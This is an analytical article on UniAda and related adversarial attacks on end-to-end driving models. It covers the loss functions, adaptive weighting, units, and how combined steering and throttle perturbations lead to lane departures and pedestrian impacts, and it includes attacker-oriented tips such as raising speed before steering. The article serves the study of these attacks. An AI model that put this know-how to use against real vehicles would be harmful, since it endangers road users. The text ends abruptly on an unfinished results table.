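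The speed input could also make some attacks more effective because of the inertia problem, a learned tendency to stay stopped. Codevilla and colleagues measured it by counting the test drives that failed because the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data.

The added speed-estimating output in CILRS helped but did not solve the problem. In an unfamiliar town without traffic, CILRS completed 90 per cent of its drives, compared with 66 per cent for CILR. In dense traffic, CILRS completed only 24 per cent and CILR 13 per cent, and some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the same failure. Making a model more willing to accelerate is not a safe remedy. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021)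 points out that it can cause collisions.

An attacker might therefore need to force only a brief stop, because the model could then keep the car stationary even after the images return to normal. Getting a stopped car to move off might be harder, because the speed input would favor staying stopped. Both predictions are inferences from how these models fail in normal driving and would need to be confirmed in a closed-loop attack.

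The same attack might also affect two copies of a model differently. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS twice, changing only the random seed. One copy used more throttle and hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. An attack that increases speed might make the first copy crash but only get the second one moving.

### How steering and speed errors add up

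A simple model of a car shows how speed changes the effect of a steering error. If the front wheels are at an angle δ and the distance between the front and rear axles is L, the car follows a curve with curvature

κ = tan(δ) / L

After t seconds at speed v, the car has turned through an angle of κvt, so it is moving sideways at about κv²t. Adding this up over time gives

sideways offset ≈ ½κv²t²

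A car with 2.7 metres between its axles and its wheels turned by 3.5° follows a circle with a radius of 44 metres. The table compares the effect at two speeds, assuming a car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. The stopping distance is based on the assumption that the brakes come on after half a second and slow the car at 7 m/s².

| | 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 13 m/s (47 km/h) |
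|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset after 1 second | 1.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Time until the car reaches the lane line | 0.87 s | 0.67 s |
| Stopping distance | 12.1 m | 18.6 m |

A 30 per cent increase in speed raises the offset by 69 per cent, because the offset is proportional to the square of the speed. In the cruder DeepBillboard formula, it rises only in proportion to speed. The calculation here lets the car turn gradually, but it still assumes a straight road, constant speed, no tyre slip, wheels that turn instantly and a model that never corrects the error. The 3.5° is the angle of the front wheels, and turning the steering wheel by 3.5° would move them much less.

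The 1.9-metre figure applies to a car already travelling at 13 metres per second when the steering error begins. If the car starts at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches 13 metres per second only at the end of that second, and the offset is 1.5 metres. An attacker would therefore do better to raise the speed first and steer afterwards, whereas UniAda pushes both outputs at once on every frame.

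The 2022 experiments with altered commands are consistent with this. Adding acceleration to a steering attack didn't make the hazard arrive sooner. It took 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for steering right alone. At 27 metres per second, accelerating at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds adds only about 2 metres to the 40 the car would travel anyway. An attack on speed should make more difference to a slow car, or over a longer time.

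If a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the car in the table stops about 3 metres short when travelling at 10 metres per second. At 13 metres per second, it hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second but brakes 0.6 seconds later, as in the LiDAR study, it hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. With both the higher speed and the later braking, the impact is at about 45 km/h, close to the car's speed of 47 km/h before braking.

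Adding a steering error doesn't always make the outcome worse. A wheel angle of 3.5° moves the car about 2.5 metres sideways over those 15 metres, at either speed. The car might then miss the pedestrian, or hit someone on the pavement.

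## How are steering and speed combined in one loss?

UniAda computes separate losses for steering and acceleration, weights them, and sums them over every frame of the video. It then changes the perturbation in small steps to minimize this total. Wong and colleagues also add two weighted terms, but theirs measure how far the outputs are from values the attacker chose. The units of the two outputs affect both methods, and the UniAda paper leaves its units partly unclear.

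### The loss for one output

For one output on one frame, Zhang and colleagues define the loss as

Lᵢ = (1/β) · exp(−(1/β) · (mᵢ(x + τ) − mᵢ(x)) · dᵢ)

The index i is S for steering and A for acceleration. The difference mᵢ(x + τ) − mᵢ(x) is how much the perturbation τ changes the model's output, and dᵢ is the attack direction, +1 to increase the output and −1 to decrease it. If the throttle output rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the change in the wanted direction is 0.3 for an attacker who wants the car to speed up and −0.3 for one who wants it to slow down. If we call this signed change z, the formula shortens to (1/β) · exp(−z/β).

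The loss keeps falling as z grows but never reaches zero. The table shows the loss and its slope for β = 2, the value UniAda uses. The values in the last column hold if the search handles four frames at once, one for each row, and the model's outputs for those frames are equally sensitive to the pixels.

| Change in the wanted direction (z) | Loss | Slope | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
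| −2 | 1.36 | −0.68 | 64% |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.09 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 3% |

The slope is always −L/β, so frames with higher loss have more influence on the next step. In this example, the frame that moved the wrong way has 20 times as much influence as the frame that has already moved by 4.

UniAda's loss gives more weight to the frames that a perturbation has changed least. This helps a universal perturbation, which has to work on most frames. Suppose one perturbation changes two frames by −2 and +12, and another changes both by +5. The average change is 5 in both cases, so a loss that added up the changes would rate them equally. UniAda's loss is 1.36 for the uneven pair and 0.08 for the even one, so minimizing it favors the even pair. However, the search concentrates on frames that are hard to change, so it may end with a lower average change than a plain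 sum would give. The loss therefore suits the success rate, which counts frames above a threshold, better than the mean error.

A smaller β makes this preference stronger. The slope at −2 is e^(6/β) times the slope at 4, which is about 1.8 times for β = 10, 20 times for β = 2 and 400 times for β = 1. Zhang and colleagues call β the sharpness parameter, although a larger β makes the curve flatter.

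In PhysGAN's version of this loss, Kong and colleagues put β in front instead of 1/β, but with a fixed β, that only rescales the loss. More importantly, PhysGAN uses an unsigned distance, such as the squared error, inside the exponential, so the attacker can't choose between left and right. A squared error would also stall UniAda's search, which starts from a perturbation of all zeros, because the error and its slope are both zero there. The signed difference gives a slope of −0.25 at that point.

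Because the reference is the model's own output on clean frames, the attacker can use any video, but a larger change does not always make the driving worse. If the model steers 10° too far left on a clean frame, a 10° push to the right corrects the mistake but still improves the attacker's loss.

### Adding up outputs and frames

For each frame, UniAda combines the two losses into

O = a_S · L_S + a_A · L_A

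and looks for the perturbation that minimises the sum of O over all frames, within the budget. The weights a_S and a_A start at one half each, and UniAda adapts them during the search.

The gradient shows how the two outputs share the perturbation. For one frame it is

∂O/∂x = −(1/β²) · Σᵢ aᵢ · dᵢ · exp(−zᵢ/β) · ∂mᵢ/∂x

The last factor lists how sensitive output i is to each pixel. The exponential in front of it shrinks as that output moves, so outputs and frames that have moved less count more in the next step. If steering has moved by 4 on some frame and acceleration hasn't moved, acceleration will count 7.4 times as much as steering on that frame, even with equal weights.

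Before the first step, the predicted steering and speed have not changed, so every exponential equals 1 and the gradient is a weighted sum of the sensitivities. FGSM takes only this one step, so the exponential made no difference to UniAda's FGSM baseline.

The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A perturbation that makes the steering jump back and forth between small and large errors gets the same score as one that produces the same errors in a smooth sequence. A frame with a pedestrian 5 metres ahead also counts no more than one with the pedestrian 40 metres ahead.

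### The search, step by step

The search runs for 250 epochs, each of which is one pass through the video. In every epoch, UniAda shuffles the frames and divides them into mini-batches of five. For each mini-batch it does the following:

1. Run the model on the perturbed frames and compute O for each frame.
2. Compute the gradient of O for each frame and average these gradients into one, G.
3. If the length of G (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.3, stretch G to a length of 0.3.
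4. Subtract 0.2 · G from the perturbation and clip every entry to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Add the new perturbation to the clean frames, clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255, and update the weights.

The step size starts at 0.2 and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 every 50 epochs. A clip of 22 frames has five mini-batches per epoch, so its search takes 1,250 steps.

The three-pixel model from the first section can illustrate one of these steps. Its steering weights are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, and its throttle weights are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. With one frame, weights fixed at one half and the attack directions "right" and "faster", G starts as (−0.075, 0.025, 0.025). Its length is 0.083, so UniAda scales it up to (−0.271, 0.090, 0.090). The step then raises the first pixel by 0.054 levels and lowers the other two by 0.018 each. The first pixel reaches its limit of +2 after about 37 steps and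 the other two reach −2 within 150 steps, which is the same pattern FGSM reached in one step.

Stretching the gradient keeps the search moving when the exponentials have become small, but it also weakens the preference for lagging frames. Suppose all five frames in one mini-batch have moved by 4, and all five in another by −2. If the frames are equally sensitive, the first batch's gradient would be about a twentieth as long as the second's without stretching. If both gradients are shorter than 0.3, stretching makes them equally long, so both batches change the perturbation by the same amount. The preference then applies only among the five frames within each batch.

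These settings also leave the pixel scale unclear. A CILRS image has 52,800 numbers, so a gradient of length 0.3 has entries of about 0.0013 if they are all the same size, and one step changes each pixel value by 0.00026. Because the step size shrinks, a 22-frame clip gets the equivalent of about 840 full steps. Even if every step goes the same way, these add up to 0.22 brightness levels, a ninth of the budget of 2. Either many gradients were much longer than 0.3, or a few pixels dominated them, or the code took its steps on images scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale the budget is 0.0078, and 30 steps are enough to reach it.

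### Pushing outputs or aiming at values

An attacker who uses UniAda can ask for "right", but not for "10° to the right". Wong and colleagues' steering attack does use specific values. For a model that outputs driving commands, it minimises

A = δ(v − v\*)² + ε(s − s\*)²

Here v is the speed, s is the steering, and v\* and s\* are the attacker's targets. δ and ε are weights, so this ε is not a pixel budget. The slope of each term is proportional to the distance from the target and changes sign beyond it, so the search corrects an output that overshoots.

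In 2017, Codevilla and colleagues trained their driving network with almost the same formula, the squared steering error plus a weighted squared acceleration error. They measured both errors against the expert driver's action. The attack replaces that action with the attacker's targets and changes the input pixels instead of the network's weights.

Wong and colleagues' formula includes a speed v, but the outputs they list for this type of model are steering, throttle and braking. A patch can't change the speed recorded with a frame, so the first term would have no gradient unless v stands for something the model predicts. This gap didn't affect their experiments, because they ran just their stopping attack on Rails, the one agent they tested that outputs only driving commands. That attack's loss is 1 − b, where b is the brake command from 0 to 1.

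For models that output waypoints, the steering attack uses

V = (sum of the distances between successive waypoints − v\*)²

S = average over the waypoints of (sᵢ − s\*)²

A = δV + εS

where sᵢ is the direction from the car to waypoint i, with 0 for straight ahead and 1 for 90° to the right. This is the evident intention, but the printed formulas differ slightly. They put an exponent of 2 on each distance, and they use an ordinary arctangent for the direction, which would make sᵢ jump between 0 and 2 at straight ahead.

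V compares v\* with a length, so v\*, although called a speed, is the distance the car should plan to cover. If the waypoints form four half-second segments, a v\* of 10 metres corresponds to 5 metres per second. The stopping attack on these models instead minimises the waypoints' distances from the car, which pulls them all towards its current position.

Wong and colleagues set the speed weight δ to 0.1 and the steering weight ε to 50. Most of this 500-fold difference compensates for the different scales of the two errors. If every waypoint is 9° away from the target direction, the steering error is 0.1 and adds 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss. A planned path that is 2.2 metres too long or too short adds about the same amount.

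Their full objective also penalises colours that a printer can't produce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For the steering attacks, the search starts with the early part of the route and adds later frames as the patch begins to work. This prioritises the frames where the car must start to leave its path, whereas UniAda treats all frames alike.

The two methods also have different criteria for success when the road varies. Suppose the model steers −5°, 0° and +5° on three clean frames. An attack that pushes each output 10° to the right produces 5°, 10° and 15°, so the steering still varies as it did on the clean frames, with a 10° offset. An attack with a fixed target of 10° has to change the outputs by 15°, 10° and 5°, which replaces the model's steering with the attacker's.

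Pushing is better for testing how far an attacker can move the outputs, because the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which values are reachable. It also suits an attacker who only needs the car to brake too late. Aiming is better when the attacker wants the car to follow a certain path or reach a value between the extremes. For example, Wong and colleagues wanted a car at a right-hand turn to accelerate straight ahead, and pushing the steering to the left could have made it turn left instead.

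The two methods are nearly the same when the target is far outside the output's range. If s ranges from −1 to 1 and the attacker sets s\* to 10, the size of the slope of (s − s\*)² varies only between 18 and 22, so the push toward the target is almost equally strong at every value of s. Some attacks on trajectory planners instead use a loss based on collisions.

### How a change of units changes the attack

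A fixed weighting has a clear meaning only if the units are fixed too. The table shows this for an FGSM attack on the three-pixel model, with a budget of 2 and a loss that adds the model's two outputs with equal weights. The rows differ only in their units. Where throttle is given as a fraction, 20 per cent becomes 0.2.

| Units of steering and throttle | Change to the pixels | Change in steering | Change in throttle |
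|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees, per cent | +2, −2, −2 | +1.2° | +0.8 points |
| Degrees, fraction | +2, −2, +2 | +1.6° | −0.4 points |
| Radians, per cent | +2, +2, −2 | 0° | +1.2 points |
| Radians, fraction | +2, −2, −2 | +1.2° | +0.8 points |

In the second row, the throttle numbers are so small that the attack computes the same pattern as an attack on steering alone. In the third row, the steering numbers are too small to matter. In all four cases, the attacker would see equal weights in the code.

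Squaring the errors increases the effect of the speed unit. With Wong and colleagues' weights, a speed error of 5 metres per second and a steering error of 0.3, the speed term is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 and the steering term is 50 × 0.09 = 4.5, so speed makes up 36 per cent of the loss. In km/h, the same speed error is 18, which raises the speed term to 32.4 and its share to 88 per cent. To restore the balance, the attacker would have to divide the speed weight δ by 13. With absolute errors, which Codevilla and colleagues used to train CILRS in 2019, the factor would be 3.6.

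Changing the units in UniAda's loss changes both the balance between outputs and how strongly the loss favours frames whose outputs have moved less. A frame whose steering has moved by z has exp(−z/2) times the influence of a frame whose steering hasn't moved. If the loss uses degrees, a frame whose steering has moved by 20° keeps only about 0.005 per cent of its influence. In radians, the same movement is 0.35, and the frame keeps 84 per cent. This effect can't be seen in the initial loss, which is 0.5 for every output in any units.

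### Which units did UniAda use?

Zhang and colleagues report the models' accuracy with steering in radians and acceleration on a scale from 0 to 1, but give the attack results in degrees and km/h. They say they converted the results to make the effect easier to read, which suggests that the loss used the raw outputs.

If so, the exponential had little effect. The average steering change on CILRS is 29.2°, or 0.51 radians, and a frame whose steering has changed that much keeps 77 per cent of the influence of an unchanged one. UniAda's loss would then be close to a plain weighted sum, and the strong preference in the first table of this section would hardly occur in practice. The paper alone isn't enough to tell which units the loss uses, but the code in the public GitHub repository it names should show them.

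Even the raw steering unit is uncertain. The four steering thresholds (3.5°, 14°, 21° and 28°) are exactly 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 times 70°, but they aren't round numbers in radians. This suggests a raw scale from −1 to 1 on which 1 stands for 70°. The conclusion about the exponential would still hold on that scale, because 29.2° would be 0.42. The acceleration thresholds are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 times 46 km/h, so the conversion to km/h was probably a multiplication by 46. Zhang and colleagues refer only to "the data documentation" for this conversion. They also don't explain how MotionTransformer's second output, which Oinar and Kim trained to predict speed, becomes an acceleration between 0 and 1.

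It is also unclear what "acceleration" means for CILR and CILRS. According to OpenDILab's *Conditional Imitation Learning*, a guide to an implementation of CILRS, the model predicts steering, throttle and brake. The dataset described in *imitation learning*, the code repository for an earlier model of this family, also stores gas and brake separately. UniAda has only one loss term for acceleration. A single output for both pedals would normally be negative for braking, so a scale from 0 to 1 looks more like throttle alone. If so, the loss wouldn't include the brake command, and the attack could raise the throttle while the model was still braking.

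## How are the two objectives balanced, and must one give way to the other?

Starting from a clean image, an attacker can nearly always increase both errors at once. But both must be produced within one perturbation budget, so each will usually be smaller than the best attack on that output alone could achieve. UniAda divides the budget using weights that it adjusts during the search, which mainly helps when equal weights would neglect one output. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their joint attack moved each output further than an attack on that output alone. This must be because the single-output attacks weren't the strongest possible, not because of the driving models, since an attacker targeting only steering could also use the joint perturbation.

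### Two outputs, one budget

A small perturbation τ changes the steering output by about g_S · τ and the acceleration output by about g_A · τ. The vectors g_S and g_A are the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the pixels, signed so that positive changes are the ones the attacker wants. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both gradients have length 1 and the budget limits τ to a length of at most r.

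An attack on steering alone points τ along g_S and changes the steering by r, the largest change possible. A joint attack with equal weights points τ along g_S + g_A. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, this sum has length √(2 + 2c), and each output changes by

r · (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = r · √((1 + c) / 2)

The cosine c is 1 if both outputs respond to the pixels in the same way, 0 if their responses are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Reversing the direction of one attack, say from faster to slower, reverses its gradient and turns c into −c. The table shows what share of its single-attack maximum each output keeps.

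| c for "right and faster" | Right and faster | Right and slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 22% |

If the outputs respond similarly, "right and faster" becomes easier and "right and slower" harder. An attacker who wants full control needs both, plus "left and faster" and "left and slower". Zhang and colleagues tested only "right and faster" and don't report the cosine, so their results don't show whether "right and slower" would work as well.

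Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for any number of outputs that reduces to this one for two. They assumed that the gradients vary randomly around zero with the same typical size. For M unrelated outputs, the share is 1/√M. They concluded that networks with more outputs are harder to attack, and reported some protection even when the attacker targeted only one output. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, qualified this claim, warning that blindly adding tasks gives "a false sense of robustness". The formula doesn't predict protection against single-output attacks, since an attacker who wants only a steering error doesn't have to share the budget.

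In a universal perturbation, the frames also share the budget. A clip of 22 frames with two outputs each gives 44 objectives, and if these were unrelated, each would keep only 15 per cent of the effect it could have alone. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real loss is probably much smaller, but sharing among frames could still weaken the attack more than sharing between steering and acceleration.

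These percentages all come from a linear illustration that limits the total length of the change, whereas UniAda limits the change to each pixel. A per-pixel limit can remove the trade-off altogether. If steering depended only on the upper half of the image and acceleration only on the lower half, the attacker could change both by their full maximum, even though c would be 0. If the sensitivities were instead spread over all pixels like random draws from a bell curve, the formula would also hold for a per-pixel limit. In the three-pixel model from the first section, where c is about 0.1, the formula gives 74 per cent, while the joint attack kept 75 per cent of the steering change and 67 per cent of the throttle change.

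The split doesn't have to be even. At c = 0, an attacker who gives up 10 per cent of the maximum steering error can get 44 per cent of the maximum acceleration error. However, an uneven split can also happen by accident. If the acceleration gradient is three times as long as the steering gradient, equal weights produce 32 per cent of the maximum steering error and 95 per cent of the maximum acceleration error. Adaptive weights are meant to prevent this.

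### From GradNorm to UniAda's weights

UniAda's Adaptive Weighting Scheme is based on a method for training networks with several outputs that Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GradNorm*. Such training minimises a weighted sum of losses, one for each output, and the output with the largest gradient tends to dominate. In a test with two outputs that differed in scale by a factor of 100, equal weights prevented the network from learning the smaller one.

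For each output, GradNorm measures the length of the weighted gradient with respect to the network's own weights, usually those in the last layer that all outputs share. It compares this length with a target:

target for output i = average length × (rᵢ)^α

To get rᵢ, the method divides the output's current loss by its initial loss, then divides this ratio by its average over all outputs. A value above 1 means that the output's loss has fallen proportionally less than average. The exponent α sets how much larger the target gradient length is for such outputs, and α = 0 gives all outputs the same target. GradNorm then adjusts each loss weight by a small step that reduces the gap between the gradient's length and its target. It treats the target as a constant because otherwise the loss weights could drift towards zero. It then rescales the loss weights so that their sum stays the same.

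An attack changes the image and leaves the network fixed, so UniAda uses gradients with respect to the pixels and averages their lengths over the frames in a mini-batch. Its weights add up to 1, and it skips any update that would make a weight negative. Zhang and colleagues call the exponent γ and set it to 10.

The next table works through one update with made-up gradient lengths. It holds the target constant, as GradNorm does, and uses UniAda's learning rate of 0.005 for the weights.

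| | Steering | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length before weighting | 1 | 3 |
| Length with a weight of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Relative loss ratio | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Target (average length 1 × ratio¹⁰) | 2.59 | 0.35 |
| Weight after the step | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.510 | 0.490 |

Steering is below its target, so its weight rises by 0.005 × 1. Acceleration is above its target, so its weight falls by 0.005 × 3. The size of a step depends on the gradient length, not the distance to the target, so an exponent of 1.5 would have produced the same step.

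The exponent affects the final weights. If the lengths and loss ratios in the example never changed, the steering weight would settle near 0.75 with an exponent of 0, near 0.80 with 1.5 and near 0.93 with 10. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, an exponent of about 1.5 worked best, and updates became unstable at 3 and above because some weights came too close to zero.

UniAda's comparatively high exponent of 10 may have been necessary. Its loss probably uses the raw outputs, which change by less than 1, as argued in the previous section. If so, the average changes on CILRS would reduce the two losses to about 81 and 78 per cent of their initial values. The relative ratios would then be 1.02 and 0.98, and an exponent of 1.5 would leave the targets only 5 per cent apart. With an exponent of 10, they would differ by about 40 per cent.

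Zhang and colleagues plot the weights for one clip, in which the car stops behind a black car and the attack targets CILRS. The acceleration error grew quickly at first while the steering error hardly changed. The scheme then shifted weight to steering, and the weights levelled off after about 600 of 1,250 steps. The acceleration error kept rising slowly despite its smaller weight, which suggests that some pixel changes served both objectives.

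Chen and colleagues point out that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weight of an output that has stopped improving, as it did with two face-recognition tasks in their tests. This weakness could matter more in an attack. If the attack has already pushed the throttle output as far as it will go, GradNorm might still give it a growing share of the budget, leaving less for steering.

### Equal weights against adaptive weights

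Zhang and colleagues also ran UniEqual, the same attack with both weights fixed at one half, to measure the effect of the weighting. The table also includes attacks on a single output, which they ran for CILRS and MotionTransformer but not for CILR. All values are mean errors over seven clips.

| Model and output | Single output | Joint, equal weights | Joint, adaptive weights | Gain from adaptive weights |
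|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS steering | 23.7° | 22.2° | 29.2° | 7.0° |
| CILRS acceleration | 19.5 km/h | 21.9 km/h | 22.3 km/h | 0.4 km/h |
| CILR steering | – | 22.6° | 25.6° | 3.0° |
| CILR acceleration | – | 17.4 km/h | 19.6 km/h | 2.2 km/h |
| MotionTransformer steering | 3.26° | 3.08° | 3.54° | 0.46° |
| MotionTransformer acceleration | 9.82 km/h | 1.13 km/h | 11.0 km/h | 9.87 km/h |

The largest difference is in MotionTransformer's acceleration output. When attacked alone, it moved by 9.82 km/h. With equal weights, it moved only 12 per cent as far, and in three of the seven clips it moved the wrong way. Adaptive weights corrected the direction in all seven clips without reducing the average steering error, so the two objectives can't have been in serious conflict. More likely, equal weights had little effect on acceleration because the steering gradient dominated the sum.

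On CILRS, most of the increase in steering error from adaptive weights comes from a few clips. They added 9.0°, 16.6° and 14.7° in the clips with the black, gray and light-blue cars, but 1° or less in the pedestrian, white-car and red-light clips. For the gray car, they also raised the acceleration error from 14.7 to 17.4 km/h. Shifting weight from one output to the other should increase one error and reduce the other. Since both errors rose this much, the equal-weight search had probably stopped well short of the best perturbation for equal weights.

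Zhang and colleagues ran each attack five times and compared the two versions with t-tests. Adaptive weights were significantly better in 30 of 42 comparisons, each covering one clip, model and output, and equal weights were never significantly better. Averaged over the clips, five of the six gains are significant, all but the 0.4 km/h gain on CILRS (p = 0.26).

The five runs behind these tests probably differ only in how the program shuffles the frames, because the search always starts from a perturbation of zeros. If so, a significant result means that the difference on that clip isn't due to how the frames happened to be shuffled, but it is little evidence about other clips. A paired t-test on the published clip averages, which treats each of the seven clips as one observation, is a better guide to other clips. Only two of the six gains are significant at the 5 per cent level in that test: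 steering on CILRS (p about 0.035) and acceleration on MotionTransformer (p below 0.001).

The comparison also doesn't show that the weights have to change during the search. Zhang and colleagues rejected searching for good fixed weights because it takes too much computation when there are many combinations. But two weights that add up to 1 leave only one number to choose, so trying nine values would take nine runs. Chen and colleagues tested fixed weights by averaging GradNorm's weights over a training run and training again with the averages. With one type of network, the fixed weights worked about as well as changing ones. With another, they were somewhat worse but still better than equal weights.

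### Why did the joint attack beat the single ones?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the patterns for steering and acceleration complement each other, because the joint attack scored higher. On CILRS, the joint attack shifted the steering by 29.2°, compared with 23.7° for the steering-only attack. The acceleration figures are 23.0 and 19.5 km/h, although the main results list 22.3 km/h for the same joint attack.

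The two attacks used the same clips and budget, so the steering-only attack could have used any perturbation the joint attack found. The best possible steering-only result is therefore at least 29.2°, and the steering-only search reached at most 81 per cent of that best result. Complementary patterns could explain why the joint attack loses little, but not why it changes steering more than the steering-only attack does. In the linear illustration, even identical gradients only bring each output to its maximum, not beyond it.

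One possible cause is that UniAda's exponential loss favours frames whose outputs have moved least, so it is only a substitute for the mean error. But if the loss used raw outputs, this preference was weak, and the search is the more likely cause. Gradient steps on one output can stall, and the gradient of a second output may move the perturbation past that point. The step sizes could also have differed, because the weights change the length of the gradient. Attacks on classifiers may benefit in a similar way. *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises several substitute losses for the same goal at once, on the grounds that an image with high values on several of them is more likely to fool the classifier.

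The researchers could check this explanation by starting the steering-only search from the finished joint perturbation and keeping the best result. That result can't be worse than the joint attack's, and any gain would show how much effect on steering the joint attack gives up.

Zhang and colleagues did not report how much the steering-only attack changes acceleration, or how much the acceleration-only attack changes steering. These two measurements would be even more useful. In the linear illustration, c equals this side effect as a share of the maximum change in the other output. If the steering-only attack on CILRS raised acceleration by about 10 km/h, half of what the acceleration-only attack achieved, c would be roughly 0.5, and "right and slower" would be much harder than "right and faster". If it lowered acceleration instead, "right and faster" would be harder.

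### Other ways to combine the gradients

Researchers who train networks with several outputs have developed other rules for combining gradients, and an attacker can apply them to pixels.

Multiple-gradient descent moves along the shortest weighted average of the gradients. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), this is equivalent to choosing the step that most improves the slowest objective. If the shortest average has length zero, no small step improves every objective, as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) explains. With two outputs, that happens only if one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions, so an attacker can nearly always increase both errors from a clean image.

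Gradient projection (PCGrad) changes the steering and speed gradients only when the cosine between them is negative. It removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other, then adds the two results.

The table applies these rules to the linear illustration, with a steering gradient of length 1 and an acceleration gradient of length 3. Each cell gives the shares that steering and acceleration keep of their own single-attack maximums.

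| Rule | c = 0 (steering / acceleration) | c = −0.5 (steering / acceleration) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 32% / 95% | −19% / 94% |
| Equal gradient lengths | 71% / 71% | 50% / 50% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 95% / 32% | 72% / 24% |
| Gradient projection | 32% / 95% | 24% / 72% |

If the two objectives are simply added and their gradients conflict, steering moves the wrong way, much as MotionTransformer's acceleration output did in three clips. Gradient projection prevents this but doesn't correct for gradients of unequal length. Multiple-gradient descent equalises progress in raw units, so it favours the output with the shorter gradient, and its result also depends on the choice of units.

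The best rule for balancing the two objectives depends on whether their gradients conflict or one dominates the other. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) compared the input gradients of several networks attacked with the same perturbation. The gradients had positive cosine similarities but could differ greatly in magnitude. Because those networks all performed the same task, this is only weak evidence that steering and acceleration gradients would also align.

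Objectives can conflict seriously in other attacks. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an adversarial patch against robot-control models that build up an action in several steps. Targeting more steps at once weakened the patch. Projection raised its success rate from 77 to 100 per cent with five targeted steps, but only from 14.9 to 30.9 per cent with ten.

*Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) argues that projecting gradients in pixel space adds computation and may lead to poor compromises. The extra computation would hardly matter for UniAda, because it already computes a separate gradient for each output and finishes its search before the attack begins.

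One task often dominates when an attack targets a vision network that does several tasks at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from UniAda's, attacked a network that labels objects, estimates depth and predicts the orientation of surfaces in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*. Adding up the three losses had much the same effect as attacking the object labels alone. Keeping only the signs of the gradients before adding them didn't work well either. Their own method, which divides each task's gradient by that task's current loss, was the most effective on 13 of 16 models. They also found that attacks spread more easily between tasks that share more of the network. Steering and acceleration share all the image features in CILRS, so a joint attack may be easier there than on a model with separate networks for the two.

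Dividing by the loss doesn't always help. In *Robust Multi-task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-max Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues compared this approach with equal weights and with their own min-max method, which repeatedly shifts weight to the task with the lowest loss, usually the one the attack has harmed least. The table shows how much performance fell under each method, for an attack budget they equate with 4 brightness levels.

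| Weights | Indoor scenes: average / least affected task | Street scenes: average / least affected task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63% / 45% | 82% / 77% |
| Divided by loss | 69% / 51% | 74% / 71% |
| Min-max | 72% / 58% | 82% / 79% |

On street scenes, dividing by the loss was worse than using equal weights. At half this budget, the min-max method also had a smaller average effect there than equal weights (63 against 66 per cent), but a marginally larger effect on the least affected task. Nobody appears to have compared these rules on a driving model's steering and acceleration outputs.

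An attacker may also want to leave one output unchanged. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks meant to damage one task while preserving all the others. For a driving model, this could mean changing the steering without a jolt of acceleration that a passenger would notice. In the linear illustration, the attacker removes the part of the steering gradient that also affects acceleration, which leaves √(1 − c²) of the maximum steering error. This falls from 87 per cent at c = 0.5 to 44 per cent at c = 0.9, because the two outputs respond more similarly to the image as c rises.

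## How large are the measured deviations, and what do they measure?

In UniAda's strongest result, a pattern that changes no pixel by more than 2 brightness levels shifted the steering output of CILRS by 29.2° on average and its acceleration output by 22.3 km/h. The steering shift is about 42 per cent of the simulated car's maximum steering angle. The "km/h" figure is a pedal command for a single frame multiplied by a constant, and no car changed speed in the experiment. On real video, with a different model and a larger budget, the steering output shifted by only 3.54°.

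### Fourteen clips and three models

Zhang and colleagues picked 14 short clips of city driving by hand. Seven come from CARLA100, the simulated dataset that Codevilla and colleagues recorded to train CILR and CILRS. These clips have 18 to 66 frames. CARLA100 has 10 frames per second, so they last 1.8 to 6.6 seconds if Zhang and colleagues used every frame. The other seven show real roads and have 15 to 54 frames. Three come from Udacity's footage, two from the KITTI research dataset, and two from a collection of images for testing DAVE-2.

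The researchers ran CILR and CILRS only on the simulated clips, with a budget of 2, and MotionTransformer only on the real ones, with a budget of 5. For each clip and model, they computed one pattern that pushes towards "right" and "faster" and averaged the results of five runs.

Zhang and colleagues compared UniAda with four older attacks, all free to change the whole image within the same budget. Like UniAda, DeepManeuver and DeepBillboard compute one pattern per clip, but they target only the steering. FGSM and Perturbation Attack, a method from research on 3D object detectors, compute a new pattern for every frame. Zhang and colleagues adapted both of these to target steering and acceleration with equal weights. The table shows mean errors over seven clips, and a negative value means the output moved in the wrong direction.

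| Attack | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 29.2° / 22.3 km/h | 25.6° / 19.6 km/h | 3.54° / 11.0 km/h |
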